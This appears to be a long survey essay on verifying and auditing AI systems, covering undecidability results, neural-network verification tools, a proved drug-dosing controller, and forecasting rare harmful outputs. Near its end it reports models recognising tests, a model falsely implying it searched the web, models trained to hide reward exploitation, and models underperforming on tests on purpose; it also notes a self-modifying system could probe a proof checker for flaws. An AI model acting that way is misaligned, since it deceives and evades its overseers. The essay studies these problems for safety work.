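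One reader suggested that if the theory is true, an AGI that cared about people would realize this and shut itself down. A defender replied that this assumes the AGI starts out safe and stays safe long enough to reach that conclusion.

### Certifying a system that rewrites itself

Computer science has its own impossibility results, and some writers apply them to self-changing AI. A small program shows the difficulty. Suppose that "safe" means returning 0 when the input is 0. Suppose also that when the system rewrites itself, the new version answers the input 0 with whatever the old version answered to the input 1. The current version is this:

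```python
def current(n):
    if n == 1:
        a(i)
    return 0
```

A program that rewrites itself may be safe now because it returns 0 for the input 0 without running another program, `a`. If its next version must run `a` on the input `i` before answering, that version will be safe only if `a` finishes on `i`. A tool that could predict, for every such program, whether it would stay safe after the rewrite could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes on a given input, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

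*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that if a rule for self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can tell for every program whether applying the rule will change that program's status as safe or unsafe. The theorem assumes that the rule depends only on what the program computes and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe both before and after the change. The proof treats keeping the same status as a property of what a program computes and applies Rice's theorem.

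Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this theorem that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether it will still be safe after the next change. The paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification leaves it able to answer only the input 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The conclusion holds for some rules, including the one in the code above.

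Gumbau Mezquita also claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. But a system could keep changing its answers to every input except 0 forever, and if safety depended only on its answer to 0, it would be easy to prove that it stays safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if designers allow only certain kinds of change, but says this restriction would reduce the system's capacity to improve itself.

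Another theorem in the paper concerns checkers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite number of inputs. For any such checker that approves correct behaviour, there is a sequence of systems that behave correctly only on the inputs it checks, and all of them pass. For example, Wolfram's Turing machine that first fails at 63 would pass a checker that stopped at 62. This is a limit on testing, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time, and proofs are an exception. The proof for the averaging function covers lists of every length because it is based on the code rather than on a sample of the code's behaviour.

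Gumbau Mezquita then argues that having another AI do the checking only moves the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system would miss some of its misbehaviour, and one just as capable would need a supervisor too. Yampolskiy (2016) had made a broader version of this argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. Anyone who checks a proof might make a mistake, so somebody has to check the checker, and so on without end. Yampolskiy calls the resulting limit *unverifiability*, and concludes that more checking can raise our confidence in a proof, a program or an AI system but can never make us certain.

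This is true, but it applies equally to arithmetic done by hand. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking can provide as much assurance as people are willing to spend resources on, and says his own argument is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". The practical question is how much confidence a given amount of checking provides. A supervisor can be less capable than the system it supervises if the system has to supply a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

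### Building only what somebody can prove

A property that cannot be decided for all programs may still be provable for one particular program, especially one designed to make the proof possible. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theorem by Rice but concludes that designers can build infinitely many aligned systems without having to decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. They can do this by starting with parts they have proved aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment.

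An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains one such construction. It assumes that someone has written a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The system runs the judge on every output before releasing it and replaces any rejected output with a standard answer that the judge is known to accept. The system is therefore aligned by construction, however bad the model inside it is.

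The guarantee does not rule out wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge for the averaging function accepts any result between the smallest and largest readings, and the standard answer is the smallest reading. Given [4, 6, 8], the faulty loop produces 3.33, which the judge rejects, so the system returns 4. The judge accepts 4, but the correct average is 6, so the alarm that should sound above 5 degrees stays silent. Melo and colleagues recognise that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

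The construction also requires the model to halt, because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. An ordinary neural network always halts, but an AI agent, which calls a language model in a loop, might not. Melo and colleagues therefore propose that every system be guaranteed to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter it cannot override.

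A system that always halts can in principle be checked on every input, but this is practical only for small systems, as is examining every state of a computer's memory. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the checking may take too long, and that halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure that a system is aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that the finite case has limits too. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible but can be hopelessly slow. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, but no computer could work through them all. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that checking a property across all possible finite systems is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying AI needs this kind of check because it might turn into any of those systems. However, a designer can restrict which systems it turns into.

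One way to do this is to check each new version with a proof checker that the system cannot alter. The checker lets a new version run only if it comes with a proof that it has the required property. If the first version has the property, so does every later version that runs, by the same kind of induction that proves the averaging loop correct. No algorithm has to predict which changes are safe. If the system cannot find a proof, the old version keeps running, so the system gives up some harmless changes.

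With a fixed gate, certificates issued one at a time combine into a guarantee that safety will last, provided that the checker is sound and nothing bypasses it. Gumbau Mezquita considers a similar scheme and objects that such certificates never combine in this way. The checker has to stay fixed because, by a theorem of Gödel's, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A self-changing system therefore cannot, in general, use its current checker to show that an equally strong replacement is trustworthy.

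Using the same fixed checker for every change also keeps the risk of a flaw in the checker from accumulating. If there is a 1% chance that the checker contains a flaw that lets a bad version through, the risk from that flaw stays at or below 1% over a million changes. An independent 1% risk at each change would make failure practically certain after a thousand. Shared flaws make voting among systems less useful, but here they limit the total risk. That limit holds only if 1% is a fair estimate, and a system trying to get a bad version accepted would have a million chances to search for a flaw like those researchers found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026.

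The gate also needs a precisely stated property and a proof that each new version has it. Programmers can write code with a proof in mind, but when the new version is a retrained neural network, the proof has to be about billions of weights that no programmer chose.

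## What can be proved about a neural network

A neural network does simple arithmetic, although nobody chose its weights for reasons that a proof could use. After each weighted sum, a typical network applies a fixed function, most commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Since an ordinary network always halts, a program can in principle determine whether a stated property holds for every input in a given range, though this may take far too long.

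### A limit on a tiny network

Suppose that two thermometers report the readings a and b, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that a network computes

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The output y is the gap between the two readings. For readings of 0.9 and 0.4, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0, so y is 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. Testing every pair of readings is impractical even for this small network, because there are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1. At a billion pairs a second, the test would take 36 years.

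*Bound propagation* sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The simplest version uses intervals. Since a and b both lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns that into a range from 0 to 1. The same holds for b − a, so y is at most 1 + 1 = 2. This bound is true but too weak, because the calculation bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same two readings and can't both be large.

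Splitting the problem into two cases recovers the lost fact. If a is at least b, the second term is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first term is 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every pair, so y never exceeds 1.

It is also possible to avoid splitting by carrying formulas in a and b through the network. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2. Therefore

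y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The readings cancel and the bound is exact. Most of the strongest tools use methods of this kind, which belong to the CROWN family.

The lines also leave some slack in deeper networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of *stable* neurons. A neuron is one sum with its ReLU, and it is stable if the sum never changes sign across the inputs being considered. Its ReLU then either does nothing or always returns 0, so the bound loses no precision. Each unstable neuron forces an approximation, and the loss of precision compounds from layer to layer, so the final bound may be useless.

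The usual remedy is *branch and bound*. The tool calculates a bound for the whole range of inputs and, if the bound is too weak, splits on the sign of one unstable neuron and repeats the process on each half. It stops working on a half once the bound there is good enough. In the worst case, 30 unstable neurons produce 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. The general problem is NP-complete, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network.

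A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the property. Branch and bound can be complete. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, so, like a type checker, it may fail to verify a network that has the property, as the intervals did here.

### What the tools prove, and at what size

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the problems:

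| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | for stated ranges of the five inputs, certain advice never (or always) comes out |
| small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label stays the same if every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
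| estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | the estimate stays within limits when some sensor readings shift by 5% to 40% |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change |

The classic case is ACAS Xu, which has 45 small networks and ten properties. One property is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer. When researchers first checked these properties, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

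The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won for the sixth year in a row, solving 3,164 of them with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by having Claude write the code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for a counterexample to each property and then ran bound propagation once or twice, still solved 1,551.

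These totals partly reflect which problems people submit, and submitters usually pick networks that current tools have a chance of handling. One of this year's sets shows results without that selection. Its proposer trained image classifiers to be easy to verify and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. About 5% remained undecided, and for one network 14%. The training also reduces accuracy. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel labelled 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and the tool could prove that the correct label would survive the changes for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

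The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but a proof may be feasible if only one pixel of one photograph is allowed to change, because most of the neurons are then likely to be stable. The tools can fail on a far smaller network if every pixel is allowed to change a lot. Proofs about large networks therefore usually concern a small neighbourhood around one input.

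That kind of property, called *local robustness*, requires only that the label be the same throughout the neighbourhood, and covers no image outside it. A defective network can even satisfy a robustness property by a wider margin than a correct one. One example is the learned averaging function whose third weight stayed at 0 because the third thermometer was unplugged during training. A robustness property might require that the output move by at most 0.1 when each reading moves by at most 0.1. With correct weights of one-third, the output can move by exactly 0.1. The defective function's output moves by at most 0.067, because the third reading has no effect on it. Requiring that the result never lie below the smallest reading would expose the fault.

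The sentence filter has a similar limit. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network labels the list. In the problem as first proposed, a box was drawn around the lists for sentences in which a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, together with generated paraphrases. A proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produces the numbers, so a paraphrase that nobody generated may land outside the box.

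Until this year, the competition's property format could not express comparisons between several runs of the same network. The new version can, and the 2026 problems include one set on monotonicity for ACAS Xu. People can now also submit metamorphic relations to the tools directly, because these relations compare runs. One example is the requirement that the average rise by 1 when every reading rises by 1.

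### Faults in the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. This happened once with the winner, 94 times with NeuralSAT and 955 times with a new tool called Agate. Agate's author partly blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Verifiers are ordinary software and belong to the trusted computing base of any proof they produce.

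Ladner and colleagues can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so they treat it as correct unless another tool finds one. If every tool misses a counterexample, they accept a false claim. Two sets of problems address this. In one, the proposers planted counterexamples where the usual searches seldom find them. The other consists of logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as networks. In the long term, the organisers would like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks Lean proofs.

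### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounded ones

The proof that y ≤ 1 used exact arithmetic. Computers usually run networks with 32-bit numbers and round after every operation, so the program computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Rounding also caused errors in the Patriot missile system's clock.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example using SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, its output always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives the slightly lower value of about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input takes the denominator past 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart, and rounding makes it slightly too large. A proof in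 exact arithmetic that the output never falls would therefore not hold for the program.

A difference in the eighth decimal place usually matters only when a property holds narrowly, or when an adversary searches for an input at which rounding changes the result. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to break robustness claims that a verifier had approved. Rounding has also caused trouble in VNN-COMP. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both would count as right. This year a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and one whose outputs miss their limits by up to 0.0001 can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

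One way to close the gap is to treat the network as a C program and give it to general software verifiers, which model rounding precisely. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 programs with known answers, though for some programs taken from VNN-COMP the answers came from earlier tools. On average, a verifier was right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3% and undecided on the rest. The average success rate was 42% for single layers and below 10% for whole networks. On one set of three networks, each with at most 64 neurons per layer, no verifier solved anything.

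Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, approved ten programs that broke their properties. The study also uncovered an old fault in ESBMC, a verifier that the researchers help develop. Versions from 2022 and 2023 seemed much improved, but a mistake in an unrelated part of the tool made many of the extra answers wrong. Nobody noticed until the first edition of the benchmark supplied known answers to compare with. Wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero.

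In TorchLean, George and colleagues define the network inside Lean. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file that they verify in a second, and run the network in a third. Each conversion can change the network slightly, for example by adding a list of numbers along the wrong axis of a table. If that happens, the proof applies to a different network from the one in use. TorchLean uses the same definition to train the network, run it and prove properties of it. The definition can use exact numbers, intervals or a model of 32-bit arithmetic that includes rounding.

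Training under the exact model of 32-bit arithmetic is much slower. In one experiment on a neural controller, a training step took about 1,212 seconds under that model and 0.015 seconds in the usual software. The bounds that Lean can check are also weaker. On 30 robustness problems with handwritten digits, interval bounds proved none and Lean's version of CROWN proved 6. An outside program found bounds good enough for 13, but those count as proved only after Lean has replayed them. The replay itself used the computer's fast built-in arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot inspect. The proof also doesn't cover code for graphics chips, on which most networks run. The researchers list as an assumption that this code agrees with the formal definition.

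### A dosing controller inside a larger proof

People usually want a guarantee that an aircraft stays clear of others, or that a patient never receives too much of a drug over weeks of treatment, rather than a bound on one output. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) works through a drug-dosing case.

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fails to cure at low ones. The researchers trained a network with about 9,000 parameters to choose a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit L, however many doses the patient receives.

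Verifying the network and the body together, step by step, would not achieve this, because the approximations grow with each step. The researchers split the problem. In their model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the volume the drug spreads through and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates it. The rise reaches its peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). That time does not depend on the dose, so the peak is simply m·D for some number m that is fixed for each patient.

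If the concentration is c and the network chooses the dose f(c), it is enough that

c + m·f(c) ≤ L for every c from 0 to L.

This property contains no exponentials or future doses, so the researchers could check it with a network verifier called Marabou. For example, if the limit is 20 and the patient is at 14, the property allows any dose that adds at most 6.

The rest of the proof is by induction, like that of the averaging loop. The researchers wrote it in Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit so far and the next dose is due. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to peak, earlier doses are past their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most m·f(c), and the total stays within L. The argument holds for any number of doses.

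Sirman and colleagues state several limits. Rocq takes the result about the network as an assumption, with no certificate to check, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation between Marabou and Rocq would undermine the theorem. They trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate it as a treatment. They also chose the simplest standard model of the body, although more accurate ones exist.

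Other gaps come from how the property is stated. It covers adults of 50 to 100 kilograms with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C, so the proof doesn't apply to a heavier patient or one with a higher fever. The model assumes doses taken by mouth, but the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, and doctors usually give it into a vein for serious infections. The theorem's total includes only the doses that the controller gave, not any drug already in the patient's blood at the start. That omission looks easy to repair, since the leftover drug also declines after its peak. Because the theorem limits only overdoses, a network that always prescribed almost nothing would satisfy it.

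### Proving accuracy by understanding the mechanism

These properties all concern limits. It is harder to prove that a network does its job well over all the inputs it will receive. Running a small enough network on every input proves its accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding how a network works could shorten the proof.

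"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, trained to pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers below 64, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, then copy the number that received the most attention to the output. A proof can use this to avoid checking every list. For each possible largest number, it bounds how much attention smaller numbers could draw away and how much they could disturb the output.

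The researchers wrote 102 versions of such a proof and compared their length with the accuracy they guaranteed. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and the guarantees were stronger where that understanding was more faithful. But shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy. A trained network's weights contain many small deviations from the simple method that follow no pattern anyone can describe. These deviations largely cancel when the network runs, but a short proof has to assume the worst case for each, and those add up, much as the intervals gave 2 instead of 1.

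Follow-up work has stayed with tiny networks. Chun Hei Yip, with Agrawal, Gross and others, explained how one part of a small transformer adds numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, well enough to bound its behaviour without checking every combination. Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross, studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of the networks they trained, their explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy that could be checked faster than trying every input. These tasks have exact answers, but nobody could write down what accuracy would mean in such a theorem about a chatbot.

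*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, likewise argues that verification in general scales badly and that it often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form.

### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers nevertheless want proofs to be the main protection against dangerous AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. The following year they published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others. The paper proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI's actions meet the specification within the model.

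In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues mainly that we can't model the world well enough to prove guarantees about people's safety. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about people also requires adequate rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and accurate data about the starting conditions. He argues that we have neither for the most important threats. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested proving that a DNA-synthesis machine can't make something dangerous. Dickson replies that this would require knowing which sequences harm people, which no theory of biology can determine from the sequence alone. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher and the author of a popular software-testing tool, thinks proofs work well for some software, but he similarly doubts that they cover every way a real system can fail, because the model behind a proof can omit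 some of them.

Omohundro responds that designers can choose designs that are easy to reason about, build in generous margins, and refuse to deploy anything they can't prove safe. They then don't have to model the whole world or predict what an arbitrary system will do. Engineers do something similar when they calculate the load on a bridge.

The dosing controller is a small instance of the disputed approach, with a model of the body, a limit on concentration and a proof. It gives some support to each side. Dickson's objection applies to the constant kₑ, which depends on how well the kidneys work. Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, so the treatment may change a constant that the proof assumes is fixed. If kₐ is 1 per hour and kₑ is 0.1, a dose raises the concentration by at most 77% of D/V. If the patient is at 14 and the limit is 20, the property allows a dose for which D/V is 7.75. If the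 kidneys then stopped working altogether, that dose could bring the concentration to 21.75.

Omohundro's remedy works here. A designer can assume that the whole dose reaches the blood and none of it leaves, and replace m with 1/V. The largest dose then makes D/V equal 6, and the limit holds even if the kidneys fail, though doses are smaller. But someone first has to notice that kₑ can change. A margin covers errors only in quantities that the model includes, so it does not account for a nurse giving the patient an extra dose by hand.

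Tegmark also proposes avoiding the need to verify the network at all. An AI would instead write ordinary software together with a proof that it meets its specification, much as Claude did when it converted the zlib library into Lean. The software could also come from a trained network. Tegmark worked with Eric Michaud and others on a method that examines a small network and rewrites what it has learned as a short program. In 2024 the method succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks. It would turn the learned averaging function into a line of code that adds the readings and divides by three. If the function had the dead third weight, the code would reproduce the fault, but a person can spot a missing reading much more easily in one line of code than in a large set of weights.

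The dosing controller could use this idea while keeping its network. A line of ordinary code could cut every dose to at most (L − c)/m:

```python
dose = min(network_dose, (limit - c) / m)
```

Like the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed, this line makes the guarantee independent of the model inside. With a further check that no dose is negative, the induction can be proved in Rocq without Marabou, whatever the network's size. Where a safe limit is easy to calculate, Tegmark's approach seems better than verifying the weights. It is less useful for an image classifier, because no short program can check whether a picture shows a stop sign. Proofs about the network itself remain useful there, even though they cover only a neighbourhood of each picture.

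Neither approach catches a defect that the stated property allows. Suppose the controller's training data had contained few heavy patients, and the network had learned to give everyone above 90 kilograms half the dose they need. Marabou would still prove the property, the induction would hold, and the extra line of code would never change a dose. The patients' infections would get worse, and someone would have had to state a lower limit as well to catch the defect beforehand.

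## Estimating rare behaviour and auditing for hidden defects in learned systems

Nobody has a proof that a chatbot behaves well, so the evidence has to come from running it, and tests can be too small to reveal rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that complies with a request it should refuse on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. To rule out a failure that rare by the 3/n bound, testers would need to run 300 million prompts without seeing one.

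### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and dangerous instructions on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. A test in which the model refused every time is still informative, because some prompts were more likely than others to produce a failure.

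Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values, suggests that among high scores the share S(ψ) of prompts above a score ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

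They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor. That factor is 2 in the invented example below, where the top two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the rest are the forecast.

| Number of prompts n | −ln Q(n) | Chance that the worst prompt in n succeeds on one try |
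|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 3 |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. For most of the work they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its word probabilities without sampling. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast this probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000.

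The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. In a smaller experiment that counted useful instructions in sampled answers, the average error was much lower, a factor of about 1.5.

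In these experiments the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and the later set was at most a thousand times larger. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The behaviour they forecast was an answer beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

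A forecast will tend to be too low when some kind of prompt is common enough to turn up in use but too rare to turn up in the test, because the line used to make the forecast then describes only the other prompts. If a model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can do better.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small set and a large one, and adjust the weights so that the line from the small set predicts the highest scores in the large one. They only allow scores to decrease, so that the model can't become predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error on new prompts by a factor of about sixty. The idea is clever, but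 developers have to specify the risk for the training, and I doubt it would help with kinds of prompt missing from the training collection.

### Outputs too rare to sample

The forecast needs the elicitation probability of each prompt, which can take a lot of computation to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

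They use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity, collect answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and the original gives it once in 10,000 tries while the unsafe version gives it half the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. In 500 samples from the original, there would probably have been no harmful answers.

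Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates of the probability of rare behaviour with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift this probability by several orders of magnitude, so a careful estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied a more controlled version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed three tiny transformers, with one, two and four layers, random text of eight simple kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method was allowed about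 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

Two of their methods use importance sampling and look for inputs that make the token more likely. Another uses only ordinary inputs. It records the network's internal activity on n of them, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. That gives n² artificial records, over four billion in this case, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The estimate is unbiased only if the two parts vary independently, and in a real network they are not quite independent.

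The average squared errors for the four-layer model translate into these typical factors of error:

| Method | Typical factor of error |
|---|---|
| the same guess for every token | 14 |
| recombining internal activity | 9 |
| searching for inputs, one position at a time and independently | 7 |
| searching for inputs with a random walk over whole texts | 5 |

The best method reduced a fourteenfold error to a fivefold one. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that even this result overstates how accurate the method would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model would not know. Without the adjustment, the input searches often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

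Parulekar and Liu replace one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their method starts from typical internal activity, keeps the cases closest to producing the token, makes variations of those, measures what share pass the next threshold, and multiplies the shares together. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, it had lower squared error (on a logarithmic scale) than recombining internal activity for all three models. The recombining method did better on a measure that penalizes underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety assessor might well prefer.

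These estimates cover only single tokens from networks with at most four layers. Wu and Hilton point out that anyone worried about a single token could filter it out, and that the behaviours people fear involve long outputs and plans.

All these methods also need someone to describe the behaviour first, so they can bound only anticipated defects. Jones and colleagues need a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour, and Wu and Hilton need both a formal property of the output and a formal description of the inputs. For example, OpenAI could have forecast very precisely how often ChatGPT would mention goblins, but only if someone had thought to count those mentions. The description can be broad, though. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" as writing code that another language model judges to be buggy. The estimate then covers every bug that model recognises, including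 kinds nobody listed.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of users can test a new model on past conversations instead of inventing prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI grades real replies in the same way and compares the results.

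In a test on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better overall than assuming that no rate would change, mostly because many rates barely moved.

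Models can often recognise artificial tests, a problem the replay also avoids. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified at least 98.9% of those in each group of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the replay and the real system, such as how the model's tools behaved, and say they have since fixed the most likely cause.

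Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and nobody had planted it or had a category for it. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on replayed GPT-5.1 conversations, looking for any new kind of misbehaviour, and found it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. The audit was also retrospective, but this is the only case here in which a search before release would have caught a naturally occurring defect that nobody had listed in advance.

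Replaying sampled conversations can reveal only the failures they trigger. Even with a perfect grader, a replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Searching for a defect that somebody planted

One successful audit doesn't show how often audits work. To measure that, researchers plant a defect in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective, then gave it to four teams. Three found the objective. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a similar exercise in which some models deliberately did badly on tests, and talking to the models was not enough to identify which ones.

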